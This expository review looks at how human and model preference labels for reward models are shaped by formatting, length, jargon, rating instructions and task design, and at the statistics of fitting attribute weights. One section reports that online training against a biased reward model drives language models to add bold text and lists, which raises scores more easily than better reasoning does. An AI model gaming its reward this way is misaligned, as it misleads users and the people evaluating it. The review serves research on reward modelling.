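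Users favoured some authoritative-looking sources over others. With the number of citations held constant, citing Wikipedia had a negative weight (−0.071), while citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow had a positive one (0.073). After reading some of the rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too out of date for a query about current events. Users may therefore notice whether a source suits their question, even if they rarely check that it supports the sentence it is cited for.

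When the researchers compared a model with web search to the same model without it in Arena's ordinary chat section, they hid the inline citations to keep them from swaying the votes.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang and colleagues studied layout as well as length. They counted how often several features appeared in the chosen and rejected answers of existing preference datasets. Two of these datasets allow a rough comparison between people and a language model as judges. In one, visitors to Arena voted on 49,865 pairs of answers. The other holds 169,927 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers against reference answers by GPT-4.

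| Feature | Human votes: chosen | Human votes: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| contains an emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| contains a link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 1.58% | 1.32% |

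Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favor length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, that GPT-4 usually favors them more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links. GPT-4 does favor bold text more strongly: it was 2.5 times as common in the answers GPT-4 chose as in those it rejected, compared with 1.7 times for people. But the ratio for lists is 1.2 for both, and the ratio for exclamation marks is higher for people. The claim about emojis is also shaky. People's chosen answers contained emojis about 18% more often than their rejected ones, a relative gap at least as large as the one for exclamation marks. However, fewer than one in a hundred of these answers contain emojis, so the votes are weak evidence either way.

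The two datasets also contain different questions and answers, and in both, a better model may use more formatting, so a bolded answer can be preferred for its content. Still, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples gives reason to suspect that layout matters too. Asked for five countries that start with S, one model gave five correct names on a single line. Another gave five correct names in a numbered list with a cheerful introduction, and GPT-4 preferred that answer.

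To separate layout from content, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that had a given feature and stripped it out, which left two versions that were otherwise identical. They made 200 such pairs per feature and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and to six open models that developers use to score or compare answers. An indifferent judge would pick each version half the time. These are the rates at which five of the seven judges preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half:

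| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

Four of these five judges strongly favoured bold text, but their preference for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%, so they can't all accurately reflect what human readers want. ArmoRM is especially relevant to attribute weights because it scores answers on several named qualities before combining the scores into a reward. It was close to indifferent about lists and emojis, which suggests that scoring qualities separately helps. However, it chose the bold version 98% of the time, so naming the qualities evidently didn't keep bold text from influencing the scores.

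A judge can have good reasons to prefer the version with a list or link, since a passage written as a list may read awkwardly without its bullets, and deleting a link removes information. Bold text is the cleanest test of formatting bias because removing it leaves the words unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also found examples in which bold formatting led GPT-4 to choose an answer with worse content.

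GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the problem persists. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents a benchmark in which the same scientific idea appears in several writing styles, and finds that style biases language models' judgements.

### How few examples it takes

Some of a reward model's preference for formatting must come from its training data. To find out how much biased data creates this preference, Zhang and colleagues first removed every example containing the feature under study from a set of 71,600 comparisons. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always beat the same answer without the formatting, and retrained the model.

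Extra pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% and the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. Doubling the list examples from 0.7% to 1.4% added only two more points, so the first hundred or so pairs produced most of the increase.

The experiment's design made the bias easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all other examples of the feature, so the added pairs were the only evidence the reward model had about lists or bold text, and they all favored the same format. The two answers in each pair had the same content, so only the formatting could explain the label. Ordinary preference data contain thousands of lists, some in winning answers and some in losing ones, so a hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect there. The experiment is better evidence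 about rare features such as bold text, which appears in only about 2% of the answers in one large training collection that Zhang and colleagues examined. A consistent habit among a few raters could supply much of what a reward model learns about such a feature.

Deleting examples is also a poor fix. Removing every pair with list or bold formatting from the training data discarded 57% of the comparisons and produced a reward model that was worse at picking good answers.

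Training a language model against a biased reward model strengthens the bias. Zhang and colleagues compared *offline* training, in which the language model learns from a single batch of its answers scored by the reward model, with *online* training, in which it keeps producing new answers and receiving new scores. If bold text raises the scores in one online round, the model can use more of it in the next. Online training raised the use of bold text and lists well above the level that offline training reached. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the bias already matched that of offline training on 60,000, and it kept growing in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can add bullets far more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

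The habit is visible in models that did well on AlpacaEval. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma 2, used bold text in 96% of its answers. People may like some bold text without wanting it in almost everything they read.

### When a model exaggerates a cue

To test whether a reward model exaggerates a human preference, people and the model must evaluate the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one cue. A language model first rewrote an answer to strengthen the cue, for instance by padding it, and then rewrote the result back to the original style. The study compared these two rewritten versions so that neither had the advantage of being an unedited original. It made about 100 pairs for each of five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote was taken as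 the human preference. Four open reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 comparisons, scored the same pairs.

The reward models scored the padded answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. The gap was just as wide for jargon, at 47.5% against 20.9%. Lists showed almost no gap, with the models scoring the list higher 89.5% of the time and people preferring it about equally often. Across all five cues, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Some of that is noise, because three other people could easily have produced a different majority, but noise wouldn't favor padding and jargon so consistently.

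A positive weight on length in ordinary preference data is weak evidence that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers usually contain more information. Arena voters chose answers that were longer on average, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted longer explanations more, but those explanations also gave more reasons. People disliked the added length in the edited pairs, where the longer version added little new content. Raters also saw the two versions side by side, which made the padding easy to spot.

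The edits changed more than length, though. The study's sample answer about exercise uses the phrase "improves cardiovascular health", while the padded version uses "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". People may have rejected the stilted wording more than the length. The padded version also adds specifics, such as 30 minutes of exercise a day, which could count in its favour.

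If nearly everyone prefers a list when the content is the same, the reason may be that lists are easier to read, which is a real benefit. This preference is a rater shortcut only when the layout leads someone to believe that an answer is more accurate or thorough than it is. The experiment recorded which answer people preferred but not what they believed about it, so it can't separate these two explanations.

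The study examined 2,500 of the reward models' training comparisons, whose labels it describes as human, to find the source of the models' preferences. Answers with list formatting beat answers without it 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. The models also favor lists and jargon, and the study concludes that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training labels.

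This explanation works for lists and perhaps for jargon, but the study's counts make it hard to accept for length and vagueness. In the training sample, when the study marked only one answer as long, that answer won about 46% of the time. When only one answer was vague, it won about 4% of the time. The labels therefore leaned slightly against length and heavily against vagueness, yet the reward models scored the padded version higher 60% of the time and the vague version higher about 61% of the time. The models can't simply have magnified a preference in the labels.

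The models may have responded to something else that the edits changed. In the study's printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose, so a model that had learned to favor lists would choose the vague answer even if it had no preference for vagueness. Length may have a similar effect if padded answers contain more of the phrases and details common in winning answers.

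Whatever the cause, a learned model can reward a cue more than raters do, and can even reward one they dislike. Hedging showed a similar gap, with a reward model penalising doubtful openings far more heavily than the people whose choices had trained it. On the edited pairs, the difference in length between two answers had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices and +0.67 with the reward models' choices. This gap affects anyone who fits attribute weights to comparisons labelled by a model. A regression on the reward models' choices would show a clear preference for longer answers, while the same regression on the human choices would show almost none.

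## How instructions and task design shape the labels

Even raters who check every fact answer only the question the developer asks. If they are asked which answer is safer, their labels will favour caution, regardless of what they would want from their own assistant. Such a pattern is a *guideline artifact*, because it comes from the rating instructions or task design rather than from what raters care about.

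A hypothetical example shows how an artifact of the instructions can become a preference weight. Suppose raters see 100 pairs in which answer A leads by one standard deviation on helpfulness, answer B leads by one standard deviation on factuality, and the two tie on everything else. The chance of picking A is then σ(λ_helpfulness − λ_factuality). If the instructions put helpfulness first and raters pick A in 70 pairs, the fitted helpfulness weight exceeds the factuality weight by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If new instructions put factuality first and the same raters, with the same values, pick A in 30 of the same pairs, the factuality weight is larger by the same amount.

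### Two rulebooks for one model

OpenAI reversed its instructions in a similar way when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers, first to train the reward model and later to evaluate the finished models. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers had postponed the harder question of when a model should refuse to help.

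Because the contractors were following an instruction, attribute weights fitted to the training labels could rank truth below helpfulness without showing that the contractors cared less about truth. The people who wrote the instruction didn't share that priority themselves. The study doesn't compare labels for the same answers under both rules, so we don't know how much the weights would have changed.

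The published instructions for the final evaluation define a helpful answer as one that uses clear language and doesn't ramble or repeat the question. Truthfulness usually outranks helpfulness, but raters should choose a much more helpful answer that is only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Under this rule, a small mistake should count against an answer far less in a question about gardening than in one about drug doses, and a single factuality weight would average over the two.

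Another rule affects hedging. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, raters should mark down the reply "It's not totally clear" and favour an answer that corrects the false premise. The rule is sensible, but if raters then choose fewer hedged answers, a regression can't show whether they dislike hedging or are applying the rule.

OpenAI's contractors also had reasons to give similar labels. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time, so selection alone can't explain the agreement. Because shared instructions might explain it, agreement between raters is weak evidence of shared values.

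### What happens with little guidance

Anthropic took the opposite approach for HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the weights that Go and colleagues published. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely let workers define helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves. They hoped that varied judgements from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. These are the main differences from OpenAI's final-evaluation instructions:

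| Topic | HH-RLHF | InstructGPT, final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reward only helpful and honest answers, because "lying isn't helpful" | Truth usually outranks helpfulness, with an exception for slight errors on low-stakes subjects |
| Length | Largely the worker's own judgement | Avoid overly long, rambling or repetitive answers |
| Tone | Largely the worker's own judgement | Clear and respectful language, and no vague reply to a false premise |
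| Fact-checking | The researchers didn't expect much of it | No instruction to look things up in the published part |

The HH-RLHF instructions made honesty a criterion but required little checking, and this affected the labels. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which one click would have exposed. Stricter instructions don't guarantee accurate labels, since Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most errors despite being told to check facts online.

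"Helpful and honest" also leaves workers to decide how to judge an answer that is only one of these. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer said that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other gave a polished explanation that included false details, such as a total of 270 electors (the total is 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward model strongly preferred the false explanation. The researchers had written that answer themselves, and they suggest that the model misjudged it because it differed from the machine-written answers in the training data. The workers' labels may have contributed too, since the basic instruction doesn't specify whether an honest but useless answer should beat a false one that looks useful.

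Other choices in the design of HH-RLHF could affect its weights:

- About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data at one stage, so the "wisdom of the crowd" that Bai and colleagues hoped for came from a small crowd. They chose whom to keep by the quality of the workers' conversations rather than their labels, and later found that workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.
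- The dataset leaves out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This removes many near-ties and probably makes the fitted weights larger than they would be across all pairs.
- In about 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, workers had to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, a practice called *red-teaming*, and then choose the *more* harmful answer. The public dataset lists the other answer as the preferred one.

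The reversed question in the red-teaming data, which asked workers to pick the more harmful answer, matters most for interpretation. A worker who marks instructions for a burglary as more harmful than a refusal has classified the two answers correctly. In a regression, that judgement counts in favour of the refusal, even if the worker would find refusals irritating in ordinary use. Bai and colleagues later regretted the design because they believed it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers mainly choose the more beneficial answer.

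### Examples that people copy

Instructions usually come with examples, and people may copy features of an example that have nothing to do with the task. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this in 14 language-understanding tests with questions written by crowdworkers. For each test, they found the most common opening or phrase among the example questions in the instructions, then counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the workers' questions. In one test, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions used some variant of "What is the name".

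These counts alone don't show that workers copied the examples, because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. In the MultiRC test, only one of the seven examples began with "What" and a verb such as "is" or "did", but 38% of the training questions did. Workers could easily have started questions that way without an example.

In a small experiment, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. When the task was to ask about the duration of events, 68% of the questions contained "how long" with examples and 38% without. For questions that required working out who or what a passage referred to, the dominant pattern appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The task itself led to some of the "how long" questions, but the examples made the phrase much more common.

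The participants wrote questions, though, whereas raters usually only choose between answers and so have less room to copy. Raters might still generalise from an example such as the one about Hillary Clinton and penalise vague answers where vagueness is justified. The experiment makes that plausible but doesn't test it.

### The room that principles leave

When instructions list several goals, raters have to decide which takes priority. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom *alignment discretion* and compare it to the discretion of judges, who apply broad principles to cases that the law doesn't settle.

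To measure how often principles agree or conflict, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project that collected them from the public. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which answer followed each principle better, or whether the principle favoured neither. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups: *consensus*, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; *conflict*, where at least two principles favour different answers; and *indifference*, where no principle favours either answer. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs in the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

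For those pairs, the researchers counted how often the human label agreed with each principle. They summarised the counts with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a label agrees with principle c over principle d is σ(w_c − w_d). The resulting priorities are a kind of attribute weight. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful ranked near the bottom. Buyl and colleagues note that this fits a dataset about avoiding harm. A more specific explanation is that these workers were told to pick the more harmful answer, which largely determined in advance that helpfulness would rank low.

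PKU-SafeRLHF provides the most direct evidence that the question raters are asked shapes the weights. It has three sets of human labels for the same pairs of answers: which is better in general, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles separately for each set. The general ranking ordered 25.6% of principle pairs differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32.1% differently from the safety ranking. The prompts and answers were identical, so they can't explain these differences.

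Some of that disagreement must be noise, because two sets of labels for the same question would also produce slightly different rankings. For comparison, reward models trained on the general labels disagreed with the human ranking on about 16% of the pairs. Asking people about safety instead of overall quality therefore changed the priorities about twice as much as replacing the people with a model trained to imitate them. The result for helpfulness is in the same direction but less certain, because the standard errors are about four percentage points.

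Raters also went against the principles when the principles agreed, in 28.9% of these consensus cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF with the general question. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, while a philosophical response, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), would instead describe them as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions are harsh on the HH-RLHF workers, who had no list of principles to read. Consensus is also a weak condition, since a single principle can create it when the other 20 favor neither response.

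GPT-4o's own judgements are another source of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus in 9.3% of the HH-RLHF cases where it expressed a preference, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6%. GPT-4o contradicted itself less than 1% of the time, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. The 28.9% combines careless labels, GPT-4o's mistakes and reasonable choices based on something outside the 21 principles, so it is better read as an upper limit on arbitrariness than as a measurement.

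### When datasets disagree

If instructions and design shape the labels, the same attribute may have opposite weights in different datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such reversals without choosing the attributes in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each difference with a few recurring features. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair.
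2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's values better than chance.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

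The first two steps identify what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the paired answers differ, without using the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show whether raters value politeness. The third step finds the *expressed preferences*, the differences that correlate with an answer winning or losing. A missing or near-zero weight can therefore mean that raters didn't care about an attribute or that they had no chance to choose based on it.

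The features capture much of what is predictable in the choices, achieving on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where raters had explained their choices, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. As Movva and colleagues acknowledge, the effects are correlations, so a feature may predict a choice without having caused it.

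These are some of the largest contrasts, with the change in win rate that goes with each feature:

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | visitors voting on answers to their own prompts | refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | paid workers, some of them red-teaming | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
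| Reddit | readers upvoting comments | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | participants discussing values and contested topics | asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 points |

The two groups had different tasks, so the same person could produce both patterns of labels on refusals without changing their views on safety. An Arena visitor who types a sexual or illegal request presumably wants an answer, and votes against the model that refuses. An HH-RLHF worker may type a similar request because the job is to provoke a bad answer, and then labels that answer as the more harmful one.

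The results on definitive answers conflict less than they appear to, because a definite answer about how to fix a bicycle is different from a definite opinion on abortion. PRISM participants also disliked answers that refused to express any opinion on controversial topics (−14 points), so they seem to have wanted engagement with some balance.

Movva and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which a language model labelled 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for the same features. Several features still had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the features tested. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic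 Monoculture*.

Instructions can explain only part of this. Reddit's voters had no rating guide, but they were also judging comments written by people rather than models, in forums with their own customs. The datasets also differ in their prompts and raters. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs were 48 points less likely to win than answers with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A dataset with more of these raters would have a different weight under the same instructions.

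PRISM and Community Alignment come close to a test of this, because both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers still varied in very different ways. PRISM's answers came from many models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four responses with "diverse values", and they varied more in what they recommended.

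That prompt probably explains one of the strangest weights in the study. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The model had been instructed to vary its values, and it brought up the subject when nobody had asked about it. The weight therefore reflects how the researchers produced the answers more than the raters' views on the environment.

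Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their study doesn't measure how much raters value accuracy. They reasoned that correctness might dominate raters' choices on those questions, and that the numerical representations of the answers probably don't capture it. Their results lack a factuality feature because of this design.

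The researchers also considered Arena's votes against refusals unsafe, so they reversed the label on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. The same approach, applied to Arena's rankings, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points and moved it past Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is a reasonable way to build a safer model, but a refusal weight fitted to the edited labels would partly reflect the researchers' policy, much as the HH-RLHF weights partly reflect the red-teaming instructions.

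### What people hear about a model beforehand

Task design also includes what people are told before they start. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this with random assignment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, so unlike the comparison of datasets, their experiment can separate the effect of a description from differences between people. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described it accurately or presented it as a better or worse model. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

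Before using the model, participants who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The researchers tested the initial gap and the changes in people's ratings, but not the gap that remained. The remaining gap may understate the description's effect because, by design, participants given flattering descriptions used weaker models on average.

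The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability (a standardised effect of 0.44). The model's description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.28), though a study of this size could miss a small one. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only modestly with human ratings (about 0.30), although the human raters agreed with one another no better. The best predictors of a change in someone's opinion of the model were whether it had met their expectations and how much more capable they felt working with it. The quality of their work didn't predict a change.

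Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, partly measure how well a model lives up to its reputation. The experiment supports this for ratings from people who know which model they are rating, such as feedback inside a product. It is weaker evidence about Arena, where voting is blind. Reputation could still influence those votes if visitors recognise a model by its style, as most of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study recognised ChatGPT.

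## How a shortcut becomes a coefficient

Cues and instructions influence the labels before anyone fits attribute weights. The fitting can then exaggerate the effect of a rater shortcut, assign its effect to the wrong attribute, or hide it completely. A worked example with invented numbers shows how each can happen.

### Two raters who make the same choices

Suppose a rater compares two answers. F is the first answer's lead in real factuality and A is its lead in assertiveness, both in standard deviations, so a negative number means that the first answer is behind. The rater cares only about truth but can't observe it directly, and instead perceives a mixture:

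perceived lead in factuality = 0.4F + 0.5A

The rater notices some real errors, which gives the 0.4F, but also takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have done. If the rater gives this perception a weight of 2, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(2 × (0.4F + 0.5A)) = σ(0.8F + 1.0A)

(The 2 also reflects how consistently the rater acts on what they perceive. A more erratic rater would have smaller weights in the same proportion.)

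A researcher with perfect measurements of F and A and enough comparisons would recover weights of 0.8 on factuality and 1.0 on assertiveness. The rater places no value on tone, but these weights would make it look as if they value a confident tone slightly more than truth. The rater's misperception also affects which answers win. When the first answer is one standard deviation less factual and one standard deviation more assertive, the rater picks it 55% of the time. With the same priorities and accurate perception, they would pick it 12% of the time.

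A second rater might perceive every error, give truth a weight of 0.8, and like a confident tone for its own sake, with a weight of 1.0. This rater's choices follow the same formula as the first's, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. They would still want different assistants, because the first would change many of their choices if someone pointed out the errors, while the second has already taken the errors into account. Making the assistant sound more confident gives the second rater something they want but misleads the first.

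Many other kinds of rater would produce the same fitted weights. Suppose a rater perceives factuality as aF + bA, and gives this perceived factuality a weight of w and assertiveness itself a weight of t. The fitted weights are then wa on factuality and wb + t on assertiveness, so there are two equations for four unknowns. One solution, a = 0.4, b = 0.75, w = 2 and t = −0.5, describes a rater who dislikes a confident tone but still favours confident answers because the tone makes them seem more factual.

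### What behaviour can't reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. The paper models a person as a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

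We might hope to exclude silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and they found that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they did at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
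- The person wants the opposite of everything they did, and always fails to get it.

A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to express any of these explanations. Every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the wants and the mistakes reversed. In our example, this is a rater who wants false answers and perceives factuality backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones because it must specify the size of every bias.

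The argument about simplicity relies on a "reasonable" programming language, a notion with no agreed definition. People who study preference data can also dismiss a rater who wants falsehoods by common sense, without a theorem. The result matters here because both raters in the example are believable, and common sense doesn't settle whether people choose confident answers because they like confidence or because they mistake it for accuracy.

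Data on people's choices can favour one theory of how they choose over another when the theories predict different choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two theories of how people judge short clips of behaviour, such as a car near a brick wall. One theory adds up the rewards within the clip, so it favours a car that is about to crash over one that scrapes the wall while escaping. The other is based on how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions, and it predicted people's choices better. Choice data can't distinguish our two raters in this way, because they make the same choices in every comparison.

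*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, contrasts that result with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which is right. Which preferences people have does matter, because people who behave identically today may be better off with different assistants.

To choose between the explanations, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that we can't infer from behaviour alone. If we assume that raters perceive factuality accurately (a = 1, b = 0), the weights are their values. People who read a table of weights as a list of values make this assumption, usually without stating it. If we assume instead that nobody cares about tone when they want a fact (t = 0), the whole assertiveness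 weight is a shortcut.

Measuring perception can replace part of the assumption. If a separate experiment showed that a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, then w = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 and t = 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. We would still have to assume that people report their perceptions honestly and perceive answers the same way when they choose, but those assumptions are much easier to defend than assuming that raters notice every error.

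### Leaving assertiveness out

So far the researcher has measured both attributes. Go and colleagues had no input for confidence of tone, so the next case is a regression that includes only factuality. The calculation is easiest in a linear approximation, which treats the number inside σ, the *log-odds*, as something we can observe and fit with ordinary regression.

Suppose that factuality and assertiveness have a correlation of 0.3. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on factuality then leads by 0.3 on assertiveness, on average. A regression without assertiveness credits both leads to factuality:

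0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.1

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. The raters rely more on tone than on truth, but the table shows a large factuality weight and no sign of a shortcut. The factuality weight would be 0.3 even if the raters couldn't detect any errors and perceived only 0.5A.

The direction of the bias depends on whether assertive answers tend to be more or less factual. With a correlation of −0.3, the factuality weight would fall to 0.5. Either sign is plausible. In Zhou and colleagues' exam test, confident answers were right more often than hedged ones, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the answers written under the cautious instruction contained the fewest factual errors. The same raters could therefore seem to care twice as much about factuality with one set of models as with another.

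In a real logistic regression, the part of assertiveness that factuality doesn't predict makes the choices look more random, which shrinks the weight on factuality. If both attributes are normally distributed, the weight falls from 1.1 to about 0.96, which is still too high, but by less than the approximation suggests.

### Adding more attributes

One remedy is to include assertiveness and every other attribute that might matter, but each weight becomes less precise when the attributes are correlated. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation.

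Researchers often stabilise the estimates with a penalty on large weights, but the penalty can move weight from one attribute to another. Suppose raters respond only to detail, with a weight of 1.0, and factuality has a correlation of 0.9 with detail. A ridge penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is smaller for two medium weights than for one large one. In the linear approximation, a ridge penalty of 0.2 on attributes with variance 1 gives weights of 0.62 on detail and 0.29 on factuality, although factuality had no effect on the choices. A lasso penalty tends to keep one attribute and drop the other. It would keep detail here, but it might keep factuality instead if the detail scores were noisy enough.

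Go and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the type and strength of their penalty, so they picked the version that best predicted choices left out of the fitting. This is sensible for prediction but doesn't guarantee accurate weights. Similarly, rewording all the scoring prompts made no significant difference to how often the chosen answers won, but the weights could still have changed.

A weighted sum also assumes that a given improvement in an attribute counts equally at every level. Raters may instead have thresholds, for example rejecting any answer with a dangerous error and otherwise ignoring accuracy. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied preferences that never fall when an attribute improves but needn't follow a straight line. They proved that, in the worst case, a linear model of such preferences can reverse which of two attributes matters more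 when the data cover some combinations much more thoroughly than others. On hotel ratings, their more flexible method reduced the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69%, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

Standardised weights also depend on how much an attribute varies across answers. Suppose an error lowers an answer's log-odds of being chosen by 3. If 20% of answers contain an error, the standard deviation of this attribute is 0.4 and its standardised weight is 1.2. If newer models make errors in only 2% of answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the weight to 0.42. Raters object to each error as strongly as before, but in the table they appear to object only about a third as strongly.

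### Noisy factuality scores

The researcher in the example knew how factual each answer was, but in practice an attribute scorer estimates this. Suppose the scores are noisy but unbiased, with a *reliability* of 0.6, meaning that real factuality accounts for 60% of their variance and random error for the other 40%. Suppose also that the regression includes a perfect measure of assertiveness, and that real factuality and assertiveness still have a correlation of 0.3. The fitted weights are now about 0.46 on factuality and 1.10 on assertiveness.

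The factuality weight falls because part of the factuality score is random error, which has no effect on choices. Real factuality has variance 1, so a reliability of 0.6 means the error has variance 0.67. Among answers with the same assertiveness, real factuality has variance 0.91 (1 − 0.3²). Only 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.67), or 58%, of the remaining variation in the score is therefore real, which reduces the weight from 0.8 to 0.46.

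The assertiveness weight rises because assertive answers are slightly more factual on average, so assertiveness helps predict the factuality that the noisy score misses. The noise therefore adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.46), or 0.10, to the weight, which makes raters look more superficial than they are. Collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong weights more precise.

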